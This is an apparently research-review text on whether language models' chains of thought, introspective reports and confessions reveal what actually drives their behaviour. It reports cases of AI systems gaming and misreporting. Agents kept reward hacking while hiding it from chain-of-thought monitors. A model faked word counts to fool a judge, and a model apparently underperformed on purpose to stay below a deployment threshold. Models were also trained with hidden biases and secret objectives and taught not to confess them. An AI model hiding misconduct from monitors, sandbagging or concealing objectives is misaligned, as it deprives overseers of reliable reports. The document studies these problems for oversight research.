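Planted causes cover only the influences researchers think of. *Would this change your answer?* starts from odd behaviour instead. An investigator model reads 30 responses to the same prompt and picks out something unexpected. It then edits the prompt and collects new responses to see which edits change the behaviour.

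For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", although the code didn't use them as limits. After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 responses.

This method also found chains of thought that gave the wrong cause. A prompt asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses. This closely resembles the stocking experiment, except that the researchers could rerun the same model with the items rearranged.

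The study then tested whether explanations are useful by giving other models a transcript, with or without the original model's explanation of what it had done, and asking which edits would change the behaviour. Without special training, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B gave explanations that didn't improve the predictions. Three kinds of activation decoder also failed to improve on reading the transcript alone, partly because their output often named both the cause and the behaviour but almost never linked them.

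Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, where models' explanations helped others predict the models' behaviour on tasks that involved classifying cases described by a few structured facts. The two findings are compatible. An explanation has a good chance of naming the right fact when there are only a few, while the messy conversations in *Would this change your answer?* contain many possible causes, and that study deliberately looked for surprising behaviour.

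### Faithful and monitorable reasoning

An incomplete explanation can still be enough for oversight. A chain of thought is monitorable if someone reading it can detect the behaviour they are looking for, such as cheating on a test. An agent that writes "I'll make the test always pass" reveals the cheating even if it never explains why it chose that trick. But a faithful account of a complicated calculation may be too hard for the reader to check.

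*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning faithful if its content reflects the internal computation that produces the output, and monitorable if a monitor beats a simple baseline on new cases. In one study, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found an internal direction associated with identifying a vulnerability. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the written reasoning reflected something the model used.

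A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether the analyses were correct. Its accuracy was 42%, even though it had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Labelling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. The jury unanimously accepted one claim that null characters hidden in a piece of text would cause an overflow, although the functions all stop at the first null character. The monitors could read the reasoning but lacked the knowledge to find the error in it. They may do better at spotting an openly stated plan to cheat, which is easier than judging technical correctness.

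In their other study, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed because of a hint attributed to an authority, but a rule based only on the final answer did just as well. A high monitoring score therefore doesn't show that the chain of thought was faithful, or even that the monitor needed it.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest measurements of monitorability, using 13 evaluations that cover 24 environments. Some evaluations change the prompt and test whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Others test whether the monitor can tell how the model reached its answer, or whether the model's output has a particular harmful property. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while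 one that flags everything scores 0.

Monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale tested didn't clearly make monitoring harder. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could sometimes match a larger model's performance and be easier to monitor, though it used more compute.

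OpenAI released these evaluations publicly in April 2026, and its reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 included monitorability results. When Betley and colleagues applied a similar analysis to the donation bet, Claude models were generally the hardest to monitor. This is a little surprising, since a careful reader can see an estimate drift from 54 million to 36 million. The monitor may have believed the repeated claims of honesty.

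### When the model has to write its reasoning down

There is good reason to expect reasoning text to be informative on hard tasks. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only so many sequential steps before it writes the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the calculation and helps produce the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards.

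*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes chain of thought as computation, where the model needs written reasoning to complete the task, from chain of thought as rationalisation. The simple hints in earlier experiments required no written reasoning. When the researchers made the bad behaviour difficult enough to require it, models revealed much more. Models could learn to hide the behaviour from a monitor, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against that monitor.

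Von Arx and Deng of the evaluator METR reached a similar conclusion in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by making the hints more complicated. When a model had to work out what a hint meant, it almost always did so in its written reasoning. Even when a model didn't admit to using a hint, a monitor could usually tell from the rest of the reasoning that it had used one.

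This argument is convincing for elaborate plans, but much misconduct doesn't require elaborate reasoning. An agent can delete a failing test in one step, and a slight preference for one company can affect a forecast without any written calculation. Betley and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their results are evidence against relying on models' unprompted accounts of what influenced them, but don't refute the argument from necessity.

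Models may also need to write less. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a TechCrunch story on reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth". In general, this technique runs some of a network's layers repeatedly before producing the next token, which allows more steps of reasoning without any text. Tasks that once required written work might no longer need it.

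Models may also become better at controlling what they write. According to Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model, which no one knew at its release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist. But being able to hide an influence doesn't mean a model will tend to do so, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models that most often admitted to being swayed by the donation bet.

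### Penalties on written reasoning

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested what happens when a model is penalised for revealing cheating in its chain of thought. A monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning caught 95% of certain cheats, compared with 60% for one given only its actions. The researchers then trained an agent, penalising it whenever the monitor found evidence of cheating in its reasoning. With enough training, the agent still cheated but stopped writing about it.

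Google later did something similar by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, gives the results. Terms associated with reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, so searching the reasoning for those terms would have wrongly suggested a large improvement. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

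This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a similar Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the model's silence about shortcuts, although two runs can't rule out other differences.

The mechanism doesn't require an intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns more reward. A model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and only the second keeps the reward that the shortcuts bring. Before the penalty, the model mentioned a shortcut largely because it was taking one. Afterward, the penalty also influenced what it wrote, so not mentioning a shortcut became weaker evidence that it hadn't taken one.

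Suppose that 20 of every 100 solutions use a shortcut, and that the model never mentions one it didn't take. If 11.2% of shortcuts go unmentioned, about 2 of the 82 solutions whose reasoning mentions no shortcut still use one, or 3%. If 36.4% go unmentioned, it is about 7 of 87, or 8%. If the model never mentioned shortcuts, the figure would be 20%, the same as without reading the reasoning.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. Betley and colleagues cite its reports that training rewards were exposed to the chain of thought in about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, but in about 0.1% for Opus 4.8 and less than 0.01% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 disclosed their biases no more than Opus 4.7 did, so these accidents probably don't explain the undisclosed bias in the donation bet.

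Training a model to admit more can also make its admissions less informative. In *Would this change your answer?*, researchers trained two models on explanations that experiments had supported, then gave them a different task in which users added their own opinion to a moral question. The researchers asked each model why it gave its answer.

| Model | Blamed the user's opinion when it had changed the answer | Blamed it when it hadn't |
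|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 61% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading the larger model's transcripts | 100% | 100% |

After training, the smaller model disclosed the influence of the user's opinion much more often. But it blamed the opinion almost as often when the opinion had made no difference, so its explanations were still of little use for telling the two cases apart. The larger model learned to distinguish them to some extent, and did better than Claude Opus 4.8, which blamed the opinion every time. Training models to give more candid self-reports therefore requires counting false admissions as well as missed ones. This also applies to confession training, which rewards models for admitting misbehaviour in a separate report.

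## Experiments that alter a model's internal state and ask it to notice

When researchers plant a hint in a prompt, anyone who reads the prompt can guess that the hint swayed the answer. A model that says it used the hint may be making the same guess. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the model's activations instead of the text, so that the prompt contains no clue that anything is different. If the model reports something unusual only when its activations have been changed, the change probably caused the report.

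### Concept injection, step by step

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used this approach, which he called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The main experiment has four steps.

1. Find a direction for a concept, such as bread. Lindsey asked the model to "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words.
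2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
3. On injection trials, add the direction to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. The activations h become h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength. On control trials, add nothing.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

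In one trial, Lindsey injected a direction derived from text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought, related to loudness or shouting.

The order of words in the model's reply matters because the injection continues while the model writes. The model might start writing about the injected concept, such as shouting, then read its own words and conclude that someone had interfered. Lindsey therefore counted a reply as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before naming it, named it correctly and stayed coherent.

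Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 control trials. Weaker injections usually went unnoticed, while stronger ones dominated the reply. After a strong injection of "vegetables", the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. In other trials, the model denied detecting anything, but its reply still showed the injection's effect. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it added that "the ocean remains calm".

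An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same directions while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often.

### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey set four criteria for a self-report to demonstrate introspective awareness:

- **Accuracy.** The description of the internal state is true.
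- **Grounding.** The description depends causally on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating its training.
- **Internality.** The influence doesn't pass through the model's own output. A model that rereads its strange replies and concludes that someone has tampered with it fails this criterion.
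- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers the state as a state of its own before describing it. Suppose an injection makes the word "love" more likely. The model might begin "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then write "love" without having recognised anything.

The experiment tests the first three fairly directly, but its evidence for the fourth is indirect. Injecting a direction for bread shouldn't by itself make a model answer "yes" to a question about injected thoughts, so some intermediate step must detect that bread is out of place. Lindsey didn't identify that step.

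### Detecting an injection without knowing what it is

A model may detect an injection and name the injected concept through different mechanisms, since the injection already pushes it to talk about that concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured detection and naming separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injecting 821 concepts into two of the largest open models.

| Model | Detected an injection, at the best layer | Named the right concept, at the best layer | False alarms |
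|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

These rates leave out incoherent replies. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words unrelated to the injected one. A model with partial access to the content might instead have guessed a related word, such as "river" for "sea".

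Two further experiments separated detection from identification. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's earlier reply, "Ok", with the concept word. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct identification from 6% to 24%, while the largest gain in detection at any layer was 11 percentage points. In the second, they stopped the injection before the reply began, and correct identification fell sharply. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do when they explain their own choices.

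Their controls also revealed a bias toward saying yes that hadn't shown up with simple yes-or-no questions. With one of the settings that worked well for detection, Qwen claimed to feel as if it had hands in 29% of trials. It also answered yes in 16% of coherent trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported an injected thought more often than it gave either of these answers, so the bias explains only part of the result at that setting. But at many other layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, which suggests that those detections weren't genuine.

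### Altered activations or an altered prompt

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel raised a different objection to Lindsey's experiment in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. The model's activations were altered on exactly the trials where something was odd, so a correct answer doesn't show which of the two the model detected.

In a third kind of trial, the researchers told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up in every reply, without altering its activations. When the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "no injected thought", Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought in 48.5% of these trials, compared with 10.9% of trials with a real injection.

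That comparison is a little unfair because neither answer describes a manipulated prompt, so the researchers also offered "prompt manipulation" as an answer. Llama-3.1-70B responded as follows to one wording of the question.

| What the researchers did | Answered "control" | Answered "injected thought" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
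| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, the model attributed the interference to the prompt almost as often as to the injection. Among the trials where it reported interference, it chose "injected thought" 52% of the time after real injections and 38% after manipulated prompts. Its answers therefore gave some information about the cause, but the difference is small given that the prompt manipulation was plainly visible. The researchers had no access to the internals of Lindsey's Claude models, and more capable models may do better. Singh and colleagues also expect that training could teach models to distinguish injections from manipulated prompts.

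The same study re-examined experiments in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. Researchers start with some sentences that describe wrongdoing and others that don't, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They train a probe on the model's activations to separate the two kinds, then label each sentence by where the model's activations for it fall along the probe's direction. The model sees some labelled sentences and predicts the labels of others. It could succeed through self-knowledge, but it could also work out from the text that the labels follow wrongdoing.

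For their relabelling control, Singh and colleagues shuffled the wrongdoing labels at random before training the probe. The resulting direction no longer matches anything obvious in the text, but it still defines a quantity in the model's activations that a model able to read them might predict. The models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always giving the more common answer. This fits their other finding, that classifiers which see only the input match the models' predictions. The control is weaker evidence about access to states that matter, because a model may never use an arbitrary direction.

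Singh and colleagues also doubt that any detection rate could show that a model meets Lindsey's fourth criterion. A simple rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size might be very reliable without representing anything about the model's own processing. That matters for whether models introspect, but such a rule could still be a useful alarm.

### How a model arrives at "yes"

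*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma3-27B detects an injection and found that detection involves more than a size threshold. Some features in the later layers push the model to answer "no" by default. An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress these later features. Different concepts activate different early features, but these all act on a common set of later ones. Naming the concept mostly relies on other mechanisms in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion.

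Post-training had a large and mixed effect on detection. Before post-training, Gemma reported detecting a thought in 42% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials, so its answers did not indicate whether a thought had been injected. Another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, could distinguish the two kinds of trial only after training on pairs of better and worse replies.

But post-training also suppressed correct reports. When the researchers removed an internal direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald saw signs of similar suppression. In trials where their models answered "no", the middle layers had often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times as much as in control trials. Some detections are therefore missed because the model has learned to deny changes that it has access to.

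In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a task partly to answer the objection about anomalies. They gave the model a prompt containing ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them, or at none, without changing the text. The model had to answer with a label or "none". Only its first token counted, so it couldn't draw on earlier output. Average accuracy at locating the injection ranged from 44% for LLaMA-3.1-8B to 66% for Gemma-3-12B. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%.

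The model's reports depended largely on two small groups of attention heads. A group of 32 in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. To test this, the researchers combined the first group's outputs from a run with the injection at one word with the later heads' outputs from a run with the injection at another. The models then named the word from the later heads' run in 38–40% of trials and the word from the first group's run in only 3–5%.

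Zou and colleagues argue that a model is introspecting when it detects an internally caused anomaly, as long as its report depends on the anomaly through an internal route and doesn't just put the anomaly into words. That is a reasonable use of the term, but it doesn't address the finding that models confuse altered activations with manipulated prompts, because the task didn't include prompts like those Singh and colleagues used.

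The accuracy figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only the concepts each model located best. The rate of false alarms varied widely with the labels. When the labels for the ten words were digits in shuffled order, LLaMA reported an injection in 87% of the runs that had none.

### A simple probe does better on the same trials

An outside tool can also detect an injection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a direction into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence had changed. On the same trials, they used a linear probe to read the model's activations just before it answered. They repeated the test on versions of the model saved during training.

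| Version of the model | Model's own answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 11.1% (chance) | 98.3% |
| Released base model | 89.6% | 99.1% |

The researchers made these injections at the first layer, at four times the size of a typical activation. When they injected at the seventh layer instead, the released model's own accuracy fell to 37.7%. The probe was right 37% of the time even when the network was untrained and its weights were random. Rubin and colleagues conclude that locating an injection can be a fairly shallow task and needn't involve a general ability to inspect one's own computation.

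The probe had an advantage because it learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model saw none. Developers can produce such examples for a disturbance they create themselves, but not for a problem no one has thought of.

It is less clear how well an outsider without access to the activations would do. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that the only earlier study to give the visible output to a truly independent observer was about sampling temperature, not altered activations. In injection experiments, such an observer might sometimes recognise the injected concept from the way the model writes.

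### Training models to explain their own computations

The models in most of these experiments had no practice at describing their internals. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, provided it, using interpretability experiments to work out the right answers. They asked three kinds of question about a target model:

- What sort of input activates a given internal feature?
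- How would the output change if researchers replaced some activations with those from another prompt? For example, they might run "Paris is the capital of" with activations taken from "Rome is the capital of".
- Would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without a hint such as "Hint: A"?

For each question, they trained a copy of the target and at least one other model on the same examples. The share of exactly correct answers with Qwen3-8B as the target was as follows.

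| Question | Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Training made by far the largest difference, but the copy also beat the other model on both questions. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access.

Their results on internal features suggest that a model's advantage in describing its own features comes from having activations similar to the target's, not from being the target. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, a trained copy scored 76 out of 100 for matching the reference descriptions, and a trained Qwen3-8B scored 70. But two close relatives of the target, Llama-3-8B and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, both scored 77. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, or 74 when given a pre-trained conversion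 between the two models' activations. Singh and colleagues similarly note that a model works in its own internal format, while an outsider needs a translation. Barez and colleagues also cite evidence that models can pass standard tests of this kind of description without access to the target's internals.

The hint question is harder to explain away because it used only text, with no transfer of activations. But *Would this change your answer?* notes that earlier results on hints conflict, and its own test found no advantage for self-prediction.

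A trained copy may still be a useful tool. When trained to describe features, it reached 71–89% of its final scores with less than 1% of the training data. It isn't strictly checking itself, because training changes the copy while the original model it describes stays fixed. Li and colleagues say that people must validate such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Do models notice states that arise naturally?

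Nobody injects concepts into a model during ordinary use, so success in these experiments may not carry over to states that arise naturally. One of Lindsey's other experiments comes closer to normal behaviour. The researchers forced the model's reply to be a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually called the word an accident. But when they also injected "bread" into its activations before the forced reply, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for saying it. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect.

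This suggests that the model normally uses information about its own earlier state to check a reply against what it had been about to say. Altering that earlier state corrupted the check and made the model claim it had intended a word it hadn't chosen.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report internal states that occur in every run. The main test used mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain small sub-networks called experts and send each token to a few of them. A typical question was which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". The exact answer is in a log of the model's activity but not in the conversation.

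After training, the models could report their top experts, their second choices for the next word and several other internal quantities, though not the share of weight that the top expert received. Geiping reduced the influence of training examples that could be answered from a simple table of words and their usual experts. He also updated the correct answers as training changed the model, so it had to learn its current state rather than an old one.

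The strictest test used near-ties, where small rounding differences can change which expert ranks highest even when the text is identical. The models usually named one of the two leading experts but could only guess which ranked highest. They may have been predicting the expert from the text, or the difference may have been too small to detect. When Geiping forced the models to use different experts, their reports were still more accurate than chance, except when the replacement was completely random, which is some evidence that the reports depended on the actual state. However, these models needed dedicated training, so the result shows that models can learn to report natural states, not that they do so by default.

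In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) traced a model's reports and behaviour to their sources inside the model. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters with random preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about a washing machine's noise and price. The training examples never stated the preferences. The model learned to act on them well before it could report them. At training step 1,000, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions of those preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never practised describing the preferences.

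The researchers then made 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate one. They measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to making choices and to describing preferences. The two patterns of contribution had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. Both tasks relied most on layer 38 in the accurate group, while choices relied most on layer 49 in the inaccurate group.

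This measure could become a useful external check, because it tests whether a report draws on the same source as the behaviour without anyone judging the report's content. But the researchers built every accurate reporter from the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one from the earlier checkpoint, so the measure may partly reflect other differences between the checkpoints. The preferences are also stable facts the model has learned about characters rather than passing internal states.

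### What a rare success is worth

Concept injection can establish that an internal state caused a model's report, which asking the model questions can't do. Changing the state can change the report, but a model that denies an injection doesn't remove it by doing so. This one-way influence is weaker than the causal connection Maes required of reflective programs, which had to run both ways.

A self-check with a 20% success rate also gives little reassurance when it finds nothing. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations involve an internal disturbance, and the check catches 20 of them. If it raises no false alarms, a conversation that passes still has a 0.08% chance of involving a disturbance, compared with 0.1% before the check.

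Alarms could be more useful, but only if false alarms are extremely rare. If there are none in 100 control trials, the true rate could still be up to about 3%. In this example, that could mean 3,000 false alarms for 20 real ones. A developer would need thousands of control trials to tell whether the rate is low enough, and would then want to examine the activations in each flagged conversation.

The success rate would probably be lower in practice, because models did worse without a description of the experiment. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of that concept. Newer models may do better, since the most capable models in Lindsey's study did best.

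Even a much better detector of this kind might miss the most important problems. It seems to respond to activity that doesn't fit the context, such as thoughts of bread in a conversation about something else. If training has given a model a hidden goal or bias, the resulting activity is normal for that model, so the detector may find nothing unusual.

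## Do models disclose hidden behaviour, and can they be trained to?

Unlike injected concepts, hidden goals and habits are lasting parts of a model. To test whether models disclose them, researchers train a habit into a model or give it a secret instruction, then ask it about itself. They can check its answer because they chose the behaviour.

Asking a model about a secret instruction in its prompt mostly tests whether it is willing to disclose the instruction, since it can read it. Asking about a trained habit also tests whether the model can recognise the habit, because the prompt doesn't describe it and the model has to rely on what training changed.

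### Habits that models can describe

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a behaviour that included no description of it, yet the models could sometimes describe it. According to *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025), one of these models, which had learned to write code with security flaws, could state "The code I write is insecure".

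A very small change to a model can produce this effect. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that the simplest kind of LoRA adapter was enough, and so was adding a single direction to the model's activations. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the model's own weights stay fixed. A habit that amounts to adding one direction may be unusually easy for the model to describe.

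The ability is also unreliable. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how often models confess to a habit when questioned. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from 40,000 made-up documents about tests in which the model had shown it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. The table gives the share of test prompts on which models confessed after the more effective of two versions of this training.

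| How the model learned the behaviour | Confessed before training against it | Confessed afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | About 9% | About 1% |
| Documents describing it | About 51% | About 2% |

The 51% is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because those models had been trained on thousands of descriptions of their own behaviour and could repeat them. The 9% is more interesting, because the other models were trained on demonstrations and had no descriptions to repeat, but it is low. The models kept their behaviours after being trained not to confess them, so a model's denial is weak evidence that a behaviour is absent if anything in its training could have discouraged it from confessing.

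### From small mistakes to secret objectives

Li, Phuong and Tan tried to make models more likely to confess. They wrote 385 school-level factual questions and used each one in two training examples, 770 in total. The assistant answers correctly in one and falsely in the other. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replies honestly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so it learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

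They then gave the model long tasks unrelated to school questions. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions, which come before the user's messages) told it to use only American Airlines, even though this cost far more. In another, it had to plan a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The prompt also told the model to keep the objective confidential. In control runs, the model had only the ordinary task. After each run, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

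The F1 score for the answers combines precision, the share of the model's admissions that are true, and recall, the share of real hidden objectives that it admits to.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model has a hidden objective in 20 runs and none in another 20. If it admits to the objective in 18 of the first 20 runs and wrongly claims to have one in 6 of the others, its precision is 18/24, or 0.75, and its recall is 18/20, or 0.9. Its F1 score is then about 0.82. A perfect score is 1, and a model that never admits to a real objective scores 0.

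GPT-4.1 scored 0 before the training and 0.98 after, with false admissions in at most 1% of control runs. The score depends on how common hidden objectives are, and half the runs here had one. If only 1 run in 1,000 did, a model with the same recall and a false-admission rate of 1% would score about 0.16, because false admissions would far outnumber true ones.

The researchers also split each objective into three details and asked follow-up questions. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none. When the prompt gave the trained model an innocent cover story to use under questioning, the model still disclosed as much as before on three of the four tasks.

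This is an impressive jump from such simple training, but it shows only that the model became more willing to disclose its objective. The objective was in the prompt, where anyone with access could have read it. The model also reported what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. Li and colleagues warn that the results might differ for objectives a model learns in training, and that a model might pursue such an objective without being able to put it into words.

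The training also made the model worse at following system prompts in general. This may explain part of the gain, because confessing meant disobeying a system prompt that told the model to keep quiet. When the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, the model obeyed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause. That seems right, since an 11-point drop is small compared with a change from never confessing to nearly always confessing.

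Most of the training's benefit disappeared when the model practised only the admissions, with the false answers already in the conversation. Most of it also disappeared with very hard questions when "honest" meant agreeing with the answer key, which contradicted what the model believed. The benefit largely returned when the admissions matched the model's false beliefs instead. So the model seems to have learned something like "say what you think is true about your own answer", which helps with lying but not with honest mistakes.

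### Confessions with a separate reward

OpenAI's confession training also aims to make the model more willing to admit faults, but by changing its incentive to do so. In the procedure described in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a system message prompts the model for a report after it has answered a user. The report lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, whether it met each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

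During training, a separate judge model scores the report for honesty and completeness, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on a task keeps any reward the cheating earned, and can earn more by admitting it. This avoids the problem with penalties on reasoning text, which give a model a reason to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

A model might still learn to fool the confession judge, just as it fools the judge of its answers. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that it usually won't, because admitting to cheating is easier than lying about it. Suppose a coding task is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Training then favours the trick. If a false denial would also fool the confession judge half the time, an honest confession gets more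 reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy, especially when the cheating is blatant, because the model can point to the exact line where it cheated.

The argument is persuasive for blatant cheating. But a simple lie such as "I followed all the instructions" takes no effort to write, and it fails only if the judge can often tell that it is false. A slight bias, such as an estimate skewed to favour a good cause, may leave little evidence in the transcript either way, so honesty has less of an advantage.

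One experiment tested the idea by having a model write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, such as a letter from a chef whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. A weaker model that couldn't count well judged the texts. The model being trained learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge increasingly believed it. The same judge scored the confessions, but these became more accurate over time. By the end, the model admitted to nearly all of the word counts it had missed.

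This is useful evidence because the trick arose during training without anyone implanting it. However, the experiment had no control run in which a model learned the trick without confession training. The model might have admitted to the false counts without that training, since it had little reason to hide them when asked directly.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to confess broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases on average. That percentage is based on all cases, including those where the model didn't misbehave. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour.

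Barak and colleagues also compared a newer version of the training with the untrained model. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the untrained model rarely confessed to things it hadn't done. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to state that it had failed an objective, where before training it might have said it was unsure. This makes the report more useful, but the model may have become more thorough or more decisive rather than more honest.

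Most of the remaining failures came from genuine confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed a mistake. There was also an apparent decline on one test, where a score above 50% would stop the developers from deploying the model, which gave it a reason to score badly on purpose. In most of the cases the researchers counted as failures on that test, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the threshold.

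A confession has a fixed format that covers the instructions and goals the model lists, so it may also leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A chain of thought can reveal such a problem by accident. In OpenAI's tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought. But confessions also worked when the model had written no chain of thought, so they could remain useful if future models do more of their reasoning without text.

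### Introspection adapters

Confession training changes the same weights that the model uses for its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead puts the honest reporter in a separate adapter, which developers turn off while the model is working. Training the reporter therefore can't make the working model worse at its job or more honest.

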